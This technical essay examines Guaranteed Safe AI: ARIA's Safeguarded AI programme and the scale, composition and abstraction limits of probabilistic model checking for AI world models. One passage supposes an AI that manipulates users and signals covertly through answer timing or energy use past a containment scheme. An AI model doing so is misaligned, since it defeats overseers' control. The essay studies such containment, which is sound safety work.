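### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction and ends in late 2027. The original plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed possible early demonstrations that included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and steering the radio beams of 5G networks. An AI system would propose actions, and a "gatekeeper" would let through only those with a verified guarantee. The economic case was strongest for the grid. Balancing Britain's cost £7 billion over 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024).

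ARIA has since changed the programme twice. In late 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop machine-learning methods for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities this team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and verification.

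ARIA then cancelled a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original demonstrations were meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it now considers false. It is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

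The original domains have produced some results, but ARIA has not announced a verified world model for any of them. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved, but ARIA does not say how many states these models have. The team is now working with industrial partners. The earlier cyber-physical projects will run to their planned end, and a few may receive an extension.

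Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the programme's plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) wants a modelling language that does not assume a finite number of states, or even of dimensions. The state space need only be σ-compact, which roughly means that a sequence of bounded pieces can cover it. The number line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on eventually cover every number.

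A model of this kind can have infinitely many states, so the relevant measure of its size is how finely a method has to divide the space to get a useful answer, as with the height grid in the aircraft model. Ammann writes that physical systems with neural controllers have state spaces too large for techniques designed around hand-written programs. She proposes relying on proof certificates that a computer can check without visiting every state. The work is still largely theoretical. According to a list of funded projects, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is paying for 22 theory projects, which are together supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages.

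The move to cybersecurity also takes the programme into a field where the number of states matters less. A program that uses one kilobyte of memory has up to 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits, yet engineers have proved properties of much larger programs by reasoning about the code. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers when it ran on real systems, including a helicopter. She also notes that the effort these proofs take has scaled poorly with the size of the system. Such proofs usually show that something never happens, without computing probabilities. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be little evidence that anyone can verify a probabilistic model of a power grid.

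### Estimates under stated assumptions

Each yes-or-no fact in a model can double the number of states, so the 3.57 billion states that Hartmanns and Hermanns checked from disk correspond to about 32 such facts, and 10^10 states to about 33.

The size of a power grid model depends heavily on what the modeller chooses to include. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a description of one of the programme's projects, says Britain's power system will have to take in millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. A model that recorded only whether each of one million devices is on or off would have 2^1,000,000 states, a number with 301,030 digits.

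A grid operator, however, mostly needs to know how much power the devices draw together. A model that records only the separate percentages of vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that are switched on, each in steps of 1%, has 101^3 states, or about a million, which any of the tools described earlier could store.

Such grouping works well while the devices behave independently. If each of a million chargers is on 30% of the time, independently of the others, the share that is on will almost always lie between 29.8% and 30.2%. But an AI system that coordinates the chargers makes them depend on one another and could switch them all on at once. Location matters too, because whether a cable overloads depends on the devices in its own area. If the model treats ten regions separately, it has 30 shares to record and 101^30 states, about 1.3 × 10^60. Three regions, with shares in steps of 10%, give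 11^9 states, or 2.4 billion, which is just within the size that Hartmanns and Hermanns checked.

The number of states in a model of road traffic grows in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues use automated driving as an example, with a world model that includes other road users, the surroundings and the weather. If each road user can be in 1,000 positions and move at 10 speeds, two road users have 10^8 joint states, three have 10^12 and ten have 10^40, without counting the weather or the drivers' intentions.

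The number of states in a learned world model depends largely on the design of its neural network. Dreamer is an AI agent that learns to act by practising inside a learned model of its surroundings. One configuration of its third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes each moment with 32 variables that can each take 32 values. That gives 2^160 combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^48. The model checked from disk is smaller by a factor of about 2^128. Six of the 32 variables already have about a billion combinations, and seven have 34 billion. Dreamer also stores several thousand continuous numbers as a memory of past events, which makes the full state space much larger.

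Weather models are at the large end of the range. GraphCast, a learned weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 points on the globe, or about 236 million numbers in all. Even if a model recorded only whether each number is high or low, the number of possible states would have about 71 million digits. At four bytes per number, one GraphCast state takes up 0.94 GB, so a machine with 128 GB of memory can hold 135 of them.

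| World model | Assumptions | States | Yes-or-no facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, whole country | 3 shares in steps of 1% | 1.0 × 10^6 | 20 |
| Grid, three regions | 9 shares in steps of 10% | 2.4 × 10^9 | 31 |
| *Largest MDP checked from disk* | – | 3.6 × 10^9 | 32 |
| Traffic, three road users | 10,000 states each | 10^12 | 40 |
| Traffic, ten road users | 10,000 states each | 10^40 | 133 |
| Dreamer, without its memory | 32 variables with 32 values | 1.5 × 10^48 | 160 |
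| Grid, ten regions | 30 shares in steps of 1% | 1.3 × 10^60 | 200 |
| Grid, every device | 1 million devices, on or off | 10^301,030 | 1 million |
| GraphCast | each number high or low | 10^71,000,000 | 236 million |

All of these figures are upper limits, because many combinations can never occur. Two cars cannot be in the same place, and the air pressure at one point is nearly the same as at the next. But even if physical laws left only one in every thousand of GraphCast's numbers free to vary, the number of states would have about 71,000 digits. The constraints would have to leave only about 32 independent yes-or-no facts to reduce any of the larger models to a number of states that a tool has listed.

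For a learned model, nobody knows in advance which combinations can occur. An agent trained for 100 million steps has encountered at most 100 million combinations, which a laptop could list. But a guarantee also has to cover situations the agent did not encounter in training, which are the most likely to cause trouble. Testing as many combinations as possible would not help, because a program that tested a billion of Dreamer's combinations per second for a year would cover only about 2 × 10^-32 of the total.

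The table includes models of the same physical grid with a million states and with a number of states that has hundreds of thousands of digits. The number of states depends more on the modeller's choices than on the domain. Even so, in these estimates, going from three regions to ten, or from two road users to three, makes the model larger than those that tools have handled by listing states.

### The exchange over feasibility

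Before the 2024 paper, Dalrymple published a plan online called the Open Agency Architecture. He accepted that nobody would know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence couldn't cause a catastrophe, so he wanted to get guaranteed bounds on the probability of catastrophe by stochastic model checking (another name for probabilistic model checking).

One commenter replied that he did not believe this was feasible, even in principle, because a realistic world model would have too many states and actions. He had in mind tools such as COOL-MC, which queries a neural network for its action in each state, builds a Markov chain from those actions and checks the chain. He argued that a verifier would either have to stop when it ran out of computing time, and so miss some situations, or group states together, in which case its results would depend on the quality of the grouping.

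Dalrymple agreed with much of this. He thought it essential to divide continuous state spaces into finitely many pieces, expected AI systems to learn most of these divisions, and accepted that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintained that a finite calculation can give a sound bound for a model with uncountably many states. If the bound is too loose to justify trusting the AI system, the system stays contained. He did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and thought AI would have to help search for proofs. In his view the hard part was a framework for building world models out of smaller ones.

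Dalrymple's point about soundness is correct, but it does not resolve the commenter's doubt, which was whether a bound could be both sound and tight enough to use. "The probability of a crash is at most 1" is a sound bound for every system and takes no computing time, but it is useless. Dalrymple offered no example of a bound that is both sound and usefully tight for a large model. The exchange does answer one version of the objection, that a verifier must miss some situations if it runs out of time. The verifier can count everything it has not explored as a failure.

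Storm did this in the car study. The method works when a small part of the model carries nearly all of the probability, as it did there because several components rarely fail at once. It could work on a model with 10^48 states for the same reason. It works less well when the model contains an adversary or an unpredictable person, whose choices may lead into the unexplored part. The bound can then rise to 1, however rare such choices are in practice.

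### How much of the world a guarantee has to cover

A bounded task may need only a bounded model. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The verifier therefore does not need complete data about the starting conditions. Ammann also argues that one layer of description is enough for many problems. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was hard to model, but adding three springs to the simulation imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most people.

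Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs deviate from real rubber, so the example is evidence that models can be useful, not that they can provide guarantees. A robot can win most of its matches with a model that is wrong on one shot in twenty, but that error rate would be too high in a safety case for a power grid. Ammann suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller when the observations stop matching the model.

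Critics think that useful guarantees would require modelling far more of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it will not produce anything harmful. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, he argues, one would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. The body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 simulated minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms. Data about the simulation's starting state would be just as hard to get. Scientists at Google collected 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

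Ammann replies that a guarantee does not need this precision. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to pair each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and a list of 3,000 surface proteins, this would take 90,000 models, each covering a tiny patch of cell membrane. A rule based on this test would also forbid some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the larger defence system she would build on it is too hard for current capabilities.

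This reply reduces the number of models, but each one must still represent the chemistry. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that proposals of this sort would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, and the calculations would require quantum chemistry. If nobody can reliably predict which proteins interact, 90,000 small models are no more trustworthy than one large model.

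Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered the same criticism differently. He proposed that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, so that the proof only has to show that the machine makes nothing else. The world model then covers only the machine, its software and the ways someone might tamper with it, and leaves out the human body and the virus. A reader of Dickson's essay similarly objected that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proof than the ones the proposals describe.

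Omohundro's version looks feasible, but it guarantees less. The proof shows that the machine obeys the list, but the board judges whether the list is safe, and no verifier has checked that judgement. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a safety guarantee. Dickson makes the same point with the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to check the onboard software, but by one analysis that he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not address the other 80%.

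A second disagreement concerns the failure rate. Dickson reads the proposals as promising proofs that effectively guarantee a rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, objected that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the aim is a quantifiable failure rate, not zero. The choice greatly affects the size of the model. A modeller who wants to prove that a grid never fails has to include every situation that could arise, but one who wants to prove that it fails with probability at most one in a thousand can leave out rare situations and count them as failures, if their combined probability is low enough. The modeller still needs a reliable source for that probability.

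Checking only a few steps ahead reduces the model further. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced AI controller works alongside a simple backup controller. The verifier only has to show that for the next few steps the system will stay in states the backup can recover from, not that the advanced controller is always safe. If each step has 1,000 possible outcomes, two steps lead to at most a million states, however large the whole model is. But someone first has to work out which states the backup can recover from, and that depends on the whole model. This is easier than showing that the advanced controller is always safe, because the backup is simple and engineers can design it to be easy to analyse.

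The two sides agree on some domains. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety in, and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. One critic, who had been invited to co-author the 2024 paper, writes that he is frustrated that advocates point to well-understood closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up to broad protection, especially if they secure critical infrastructure against attacks by people or AI systems.

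She also suggests a way to handle AI systems that might manipulate their users. If a proof shows that a problem has only one correct solution, the AI system can either give that solution or refuse, so its answer conveys at most one bit of information and the world model would not need to contain a human mind. A commenter pointed out that the AI could still send signals through the time or energy it takes to answer, so a model of the computer would have to include these. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of problems with a provably unique solution, and nobody gave an estimate.

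The aircraft study suggests that a small model is most likely to fail in its assumptions about human behaviour, because the pilot's assumed reaction time affected the estimated risk far more than the fineness of the model's grid did. Treating the pilot as unpredictable would remove the need to know the reaction time, but if the model allows a pilot who ignores every instruction, the verifier can prove no more than it could for an aircraft without a warning system. The same difficulty would arise for a power-grid controller that relies on customers to change their behaviour, but not for one that only switches batteries.

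A demonstration in one of these domains could settle part of the dispute. The critic who had been offered co-authorship called the proposals "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought the charge unfair less than a year after the paper. ARIA's second call for cyber-physical applications would have been an obvious place to attempt one, but ARIA cancelled the call. Within the programme, the earlier projects that are still running now have the best chance of producing a demonstration.

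## Composition: verifying parts and combining the results

Dalrymple expected the hard part of guaranteed-safe AI to be creating a framework for building world models out of smaller ones. Such a framework would help a verifier most if it allowed composition, which means verifying the parts of a system separately and combining the results into a statement about the whole. How much work this saves depends on whether the parts run one after another or at the same time.

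Suppose the warehouse robot has to cross 1,000 rooms, and the model of one room has 10^6 states. The robot is in only one room at a time, so the flat model has 1,000 × 10^6 = 10^9 states. In a sequential composition like this one, control passes from one part to the next and the sizes of the parts add up. If the warehouse has only five types of room, a verifier can solve each type once, for a total of 5 × 10^6 states, and reuse the result for every room of that type. At 56 bytes per state, this takes 280 MB, compared with 56 GB for the flat model.

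In a parallel composition, the parts run at the same time and their sizes multiply, so ten machines with 100 states each can have 10^20 joint states. Each machine is trivial to solve alone, but that result does not account for how the other machines may influence it at any moment. Sequential composition is much easier to automate because its parts, like rooms joined by doors, affect one another only where one leads into the next.

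### Solving a room without knowing what lies behind its doors

Even in the sequential case, a verifier can't find the best policy for each part separately. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt et al., 2024) gives an example of a part with one entrance and two exits. One policy reaches the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7, while another reaches them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Which policy is better depends on what comes after each exit.

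Suppose the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.8 from the first exit and 0.3 from the second. The first policy then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the second with 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the probabilities from the two exits are 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the first policy succeeds with probability 0.53 and the second with 0.26.

A verifier that solves the room in advance therefore has to keep both policies. It can discard a policy only if another does at least as well at every exit and better at one. The results that no other result beats in this way form the room's Pareto curve. The curve includes mixtures, since a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two policies reaches the exits with probabilities 0.4 and 0.45.

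A room can have far too many policies to list, so the verifier approximates the curve. It picks a weight for each exit, such as 0.8 and 0.3, and uses value iteration to find the policy with the highest weighted sum. This gives one point on the curve and a line that no policy can exceed. Repeating this with other weights produces an inner and an outer boundary, and the curve lies between them.

The verifier then replaces each room with a tiny model that contains only the entrances and exits, with one choice for each corner of the boundary. It connects these models and solves the combined model. Inner boundaries give a lower bound on the highest probability of reaching the goal, and outer boundaries give an upper bound. The method also works if the robot can go back and forth between rooms.

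### Patrols, packets and grids of rooms

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first algorithm to handle general systems of this kind. String diagrams are a graphical notation for connecting parts through their entrances and exits. Its program, CompMDP, computes expected totals, such as costs, and keeps the result of every policy that no other policy beats. On a computer with 16 GB of memory, CompMDP solved four models of a patrol through a neighbourhood, with 10^8 to 10^9 states, in 21 to 30 seconds. The neighbourhood consists of buildings, which consist of floors, rooms and tasks.

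Most of this speed came from reusing the solutions of identical parts. When Watanabe and colleagues gave those parts different names, so that CompMDP solved each one separately, the patrol models took up to four times as long. On another patrol model, with 10^8 states, CompMDP took 22 seconds, while PRISM had not finished after 20 minutes.

Dividing a model as finely as possible can slow verification. One benchmark sends 50 batches of 100 packets each and has only 250,000 states. PRISM solved the flat model in about a minute. CompMDP took 1 to 3 seconds when it combined whole batches, each solved by PRISM, but did not finish within 20 minutes when it also divided the batches. The model of a batch has no clear parts, so dividing it added work without allowing any reuse. Watanabe and colleagues recommend stopping about halfway down the levels of a model.

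CompMDP also slows down when a part has many policies worth keeping. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) introduced the approximate curves in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*. All 50 of their test models had more than 10^32 policies. Their program, an extension of Storm, ran on one processor core with 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute limit. They compared it with building and solving the flat model in Storm. The table shows five models.

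| Model | Flat states | States in distinct parts | Flat model | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 × 250 large rooms, one-way doors | 660 million | 148,582 | out of memory | 141 seconds |
| 100 × 100 dice games, one-way | 54 million | 74,424 | 170 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 42,463 | 258 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Chain of 500 dice games | 4.9 million | 9,883 | 188 seconds | 198 seconds |
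| 200 × 200 small rooms, two-way doors | 3.4 million | 1,352 | 145 seconds | out of time |

A large room has 101 × 101 squares, some of them holes, and the robot sometimes moves in the wrong direction. In a dice game, the player chooses among three biased dice for 100 rounds, and the score determines the exit. Each of these five models contains between 500 and 62,500 parts, but at most 16 different ones.

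The number of flat states is a poor guide to how hard these problems are. A chain of 4,000 large rooms took 22 seconds, the same as a chain of ten, because both contain the same six types of room. But composition also ran out of memory on the grid with 250,000 large rooms. Verifying the chain of dice games in parts was no faster, because the curves needed 1,767 corner points at this precision.

The compositional method fails most clearly on the small rooms with two-way doors. Each room has about 85 states and four exits, so its Pareto curve lies in four dimensions. Approximating these curves exceeded the time limit, although Storm solved the whole flat model in under two and a half minutes. Watanabe and colleagues report difficulties with any part that has more than three exits.

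One remedy is to compute only the points that the rest of the system needs. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* estimates the chance of success from each exit, solves the part using those estimates as weights, and then updates them. It also stores earlier results for reuse. Suppose a room has only the two policies described above, and the verifier has already found that the best result for the weights 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.54. If the next weights are 0.75 and 0.3, the same policy gives 0.51, and no policy can exceed 0.54, because lowering a weight cannot raise the result. If a gap of 0.03 is acceptable, the verifier doesn't have to solve the room again. Watanabe and colleagues proved that any answer the method returns meets the requested precision, but they did not prove that it always finishes.

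Compositional methods still answer a limited range of questions. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* leaves expected totals and time limits to future work. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) covers whether a system can keep returning to a desired state forever with probability 1, which earlier work on sequential composition had not addressed.

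All these methods need a model that is already divided into parts. Watanabe and colleagues describe finding suitable parts in an existing flat model as an open problem, though they note that robotics models often have this structure from the start.

### Parts with one best policy

The verifier doesn't need a Pareto curve if the best way to carry out a subtask is also best for the whole task. This is true, for example, if every room has only one exit and the robot wants to finish as quickly as possible. Junges and Spaan (2022) make this assumption in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* and use it to handle parts that are similar but not identical.

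In the paper's introductory example, a program sends a token three times over a channel whose quality changes. For each sending, a message and an acknowledgement must both get through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one sending takes 2/p time units on average. Since p varies between 0.32 and 0.78, that average is between 2.56 and 6.25, and the expected total for all three sendings is between 7.68 and 18.75. Treating the poor channels (p up to 0.4) and the good ones (p from 0.5) separately narrows the total to between 10.12 and 14.25. The true expected total is about 12.3. The verifier concentrates on the parts that the system visits most often, and it can stop refining once the bounds are close enough.

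Junges and Spaan tested this on models of networks, job schedulers and robots with about 10^7 to 10^9 flat states, using at most 8 GB of memory. The table shows three of these models. In the last column, the lower bound is at least 95% of the upper bound.

| Model | Flat states | Number of parts | Every part solved exactly | Bounds within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, smaller | 10^9 | 173,857 | 552 seconds | 48 seconds |
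| Mail, larger | 10^9 | 236,802 | 738 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Network | 10^8 | 9,801 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds |

They did not run the flat models, but estimate that about 10^8 states is the limit for 8 GB of memory. They also expect decision diagrams to compress these models poorly, because the parts all differ slightly. On the network model, solving every part was faster than narrowing the bounds, so grouping similar parts is worthwhile only when there are many of them or each takes a lot of computation to solve.

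### Assume-guarantee reasoning for parallel parts

Watanabe and colleagues believe that parallel parts would need to exchange much more information than the probabilities of reaching each exit. The established approach is assume-guarantee reasoning, which goes back to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. For each part, an engineer states an assumption about its surroundings and a property the part is guaranteed to have as long as the assumption holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu extended the approach to probabilities in 2010.

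A simple version of the reasoning works as follows. Suppose a sensor tells the warehouse robot whether the aisle is clear. The assumption is that the sensor never reports a blocked aisle as clear during a shift. The verifier makes two separate checks:

1. It checks the sensor alone, allowing for everything the robot might do. The sensor breaks the assumption with probability at most p = 0.01.
2. It checks the robot alone, with an adversary choosing the sensor's reports. The probability that the robot crashes before any false report is at most q = 0.001.

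The combined system then crashes with probability at most p + q = 0.011, because a crash after a false report has probability at most p and a crash without one has probability at most q. This bound holds even if the sensor and the robot are not independent, and the verifier never builds their joint model.

The bound assumes that every false report leads to a crash. If the robot crashes with probability at most 0.3 after a false report, the bound improves to 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.001 = 0.004. To find such bounds automatically, a model checker computes the highest crash probability among all policies that break the assumption with probability at most 0.01. This is a trade-off between two probabilities, as with the two exits, and Kwiatkowska et al.'s framework uses the same technique, multi-objective model checking.

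Verifying the parts separately can require checking far fewer states. Suppose each of the ten machines with 100 states relies on one simple assumption about its neighbour. To check a machine, the verifier has to record its state, whether the assumption has held so far, and whether the machine's own guarantee has held, which gives 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. The ten checks cover 4,000 states in total, compared with up to 10^20 in the flat model.

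The engineer first has to find assumptions weak enough for one part to meet and strong enough for the other part to rely on. Watanabe and colleagues note that their framework does not always find these assumptions automatically, but they consider the framework practical because experts often know roughly what to require. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) cites several papers on learning assumptions.

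In the usual form of this approach, a program proposes an assumption and a model checker tests it. For the robot, the first proposal might be that the sensor can report anything. The robot then fails the check in a run that contains a false report, so the program adds a rule against false reports. If the sensor breaks the new assumption too often, either the system is unsafe or the assumption is stricter than necessary, and the program has to find out which.

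Researchers are still developing the rules. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) covers models whose probabilities contain unknown parameters, and the 2026 work covers models with uncertain probabilities.

### Large assumptions and circular dependencies

An assumption can be as large as the part it replaces. Suppose the robot has to avoid a forklift that moves among the 100 squares of the warehouse. If the forklift can go anywhere, the robot's safety depends on the forklift's position at every moment. A precise assumption has to track the forklift's square, so it has 100 states, as many as the forklift's own model. Checking the robot against it is no easier than checking the robot and forklift together. If the forklift has to stay in a marked lane, the assumption "the forklift has not left its lane" needs only two states. Engineers can therefore sometimes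 make an assumption smaller by changing the system.

Some parts depend on each other in a circle. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) uses four small models to describe a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. The first gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds. The second gives the accuracy of the software that judges whether the person is comfortable, and the third controls this software. The fourth describes the dressing, in which the robot works slowly or quickly without knowing for certain how the person feels.

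The probability of picking up the coat becomes a number in the dressing model. But the accuracy of the monitoring software depends on which of two image classifiers its controller uses, and the controller bases that choice on the accuracy. Neither model can be solved first, so the program has to solve them together. Calinescu and colleagues give this as a reason engineers cannot verify interacting components entirely independently.

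Passing a single probability between models also relies on the assumption that the chance of picking up the coat doesn't depend on the person's state. If the coat is harder to pick up when the person is restless, the robot is more likely to start the dressing when the person is calm. The dressing model would then need a separate probability for each state of the person.

### How bounds loosen

In assume-guarantee reasoning, the failure probabilities of the parts add up to a bound for the whole. If each of ten parts may break its guarantee with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.1. For a thousand such parts it is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.001 for a thousand parts requires each part to fail with probability at most one in a million. The sum can also be far too pessimistic. If all ten parts fail only when the power goes out, the true probability may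 be 0.01, a tenth of the bound.

Errors also grow when parts follow one another. In an example from Watanabe and colleagues' work on Pareto curves, a part whose two exit probabilities are known to within 0.1 is followed by a part known to within 0.05. The probability of getting through both lies between 0.33 and 0.495, a gap of 0.165.

Loops can make the uncertainty much larger. Suppose a robot gets through a part with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, returns to try again with probability 0.99, and is otherwise lost. It eventually gets through with a probability between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 in the part becomes 0.8 in the whole. Models of robots that can retry an action many times have this structure.

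In the test on the grid of 250 × 250 dice games, a tolerance of 0.01 for each curve gave a final error of 1, so the calculation established nothing. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the error fell to 0.0007, and the running time rose only from 46 to 88 seconds. In the grid of large rooms, the error was below 10^-22, but this is weak evidence that the method is precise. The robot has to get through at least 499 rooms with holes in them, so its chance of arriving is probably almost zero, and any method that reported zero would also have had a tiny error.

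Errors can also disappear. If the best policy avoids a room altogether, it doesn't matter how imprecisely the verifier has solved that room.

### What structure a world model would have

A model of an AI system acting in the world would probably combine sequential and parallel structure. The system often does its tasks, such as deliveries or maintenance visits, one after another, while the other road users, machines and people around it all act at the same time. The largest numbers in the estimates for world models come from the parallel part. For example, dividing a journey into stretches of road still leaves the 10^40 joint states of ten road users in each stretch.

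The tasks may also depend on each other, and anything the system carries from one task to the next adds exits. If the warehouse robot has a battery with 100 charge levels, and the level matters later, each door counts as 100 exits, whereas the programs already struggle with four. A deadline makes it harder to reuse results in the retransmission protocol that Hartmanns and Hermanns checked from disk. The protocol sends 128 frames in almost the same way, but each frame has to pass on the time used so far, which can take hundreds of values. An AI system that remembers what it has seen would also pass on its memory.

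A power grid shows what parallel composition might achieve. The grid model with ten regions has about 10^60 joint states, but each region alone has about a million. If a simple assumption about the power that flows between regions were enough to verify each region separately, a verifier could check ten models of a few million states each, which any of the general-purpose tools could do. It is a conjecture that such an assumption exists. Disturbances spread through the connections between regions, so the assumption would have to hold during disturbances, when it matters most.

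A single AI controller for the whole grid adds another difficulty, because it can affect all regions at once. The verifier would have to allow for any behaviour the controller is capable of, or rely on an assumption about it. A simple device that limits how much power the controller can switch in a region per minute might provide that assumption, as the marked lane does for the forklift. The verifier could then ignore how the controller makes its decisions. The limit would have to keep the grid safe while still allowing the controller to be useful.

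The theory for combining such different parts is at an early stage. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops a common algebra for systems of differential equations, partially observable MDPs and other models. It concerns guarantees that a system's state always satisfies a given condition and leaves practical implementation to future work.

Assumptions about people are probably the hardest to find. A rule such as "pedestrians stay on the pavement unless the light is green" is small, but people break it, and how often depends on the traffic. If a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians, more of them may step into the road. A failure probability measured before the car arrived would then no longer be a valid bound.

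## Abstraction: neural controllers and learned world models

Composition works only if a system has parts that affect one another in simple ways, but abstraction can shrink a model that has no such parts. The verifier builds a smaller model in which each state stands for a group of original states, and computes bounds that also hold for the original. A group can contain infinitely many states, so abstraction can handle continuous quantities such as speed.

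### How a small model can bound a large one

Suppose the warehouse aisle has two squares, A and B. In square A, the robot crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to B. From B it always gets home. The crash probability is therefore 0.1 from A and 0 from B.

An abstract model can merge both squares into a single state, the aisle. This state doesn't record which square the robot is in, so the verifier lets an adversary choose. That choice makes the abstract model an MDP, although the original was a Markov chain. If the adversary picks A, the robot crashes with probability 0.1 and stays in the aisle with probability 0.9, because B is also part of the aisle. If the adversary picks B, the robot gets home.

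The maximum crash probability in the abstract model is an upper bound on the crash probability in the original. The maximum is taken over all adversaries, including one that always picks the robot's true square and so reproduces the original exactly. For the same reason, the minimum is a lower bound.

These bounds can be very loose. The adversary can pick A in every step, although the real robot is there only once. The upper bound on the probability of a crash within k steps is therefore 1 − 0.9^k, which is 0.1 after one step, 0.52 after seven and more than 0.99 after fifty. The lower bound is 0, because the adversary can pick B immediately.

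The abstract model can instead give each transition a range of probabilities, which takes less space than a separate choice for every square. If the robot crashes with probability 0.02 in some squares and 0.05 in others, the transition gets the interval from 0.02 to 0.05, and the verifier uses the worst value. But intervals allow combinations that no square has, such as the highest crash probability from one square and the lowest probability of getting home from another.

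### What a grid costs

The simplest way to group continuous states is with a grid. The grid for the aircraft warning system split probabilities between neighbouring points, so its results were only approximate. A grid gives a guaranteed bound if each cell accounts for every state inside it.

Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10^4 cells for two variables, 10^10 for five and 10^20 for ten. The five-variable grid has about three times the number of states in the largest MDP checked from disk. A six-joint robot arm has 12 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so its grid has 10^24 cells.

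Greater precision requires just as much computation. Halving the width of the cells along every variable multiplies their number by 32 for five variables and by 1,024 for ten. Each cell also usually has transitions to several cells, because its states rarely all move into the same one. If the region they reach has the size and shape of a cell but does not line up with the grid, it overlaps up to 32 cells for five variables and up to 1,024 for ten.

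Refinement starts with a coarse grouping and splits only the groups that make the bounds loose. Splitting the aisle into A and B gives the exact answer of 0.1. The verifier doesn't need to split groups that the robot never enters or groups whose members all behave alike.

The savings from refinement depend on how many cells need splitting. A coarse grid with ten cells for each of five variables has 100,000 cells. If 1% of them need full precision, the verifier splits 1,000 cells into 100,000 pieces each and ends up with about 10^8 cells instead of 10^10. With ten variables, splitting 1% reduces 10^20 cells to 10^18, which is still far too many. Refinement helps most when the system stays in a small part of its state space, as a well-controlled system often does.

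### Boxes around a neural controller

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used abstraction to check two neural networks that balance a pole. Each network has three layers of 64 units and was trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. One controls a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed. The other controls a cart with a pole on top, whose state also includes the cart's position and speed. The equations of motion are known, and the only random event is a fault that carries out an action twice, with probability 0.2 in each step.

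Their program, MOSAIC, starts with a box of states, such as all angles and speeds within certain ranges. To determine what the network does in this box, it computes limits on the network's output for the whole box at once. If the limits show that the network takes the same action everywhere in the box, for example pushing left, MOSAIC moves on. If the limits are inconclusive, it halves the box along its longest side and repeats the computation on each half.

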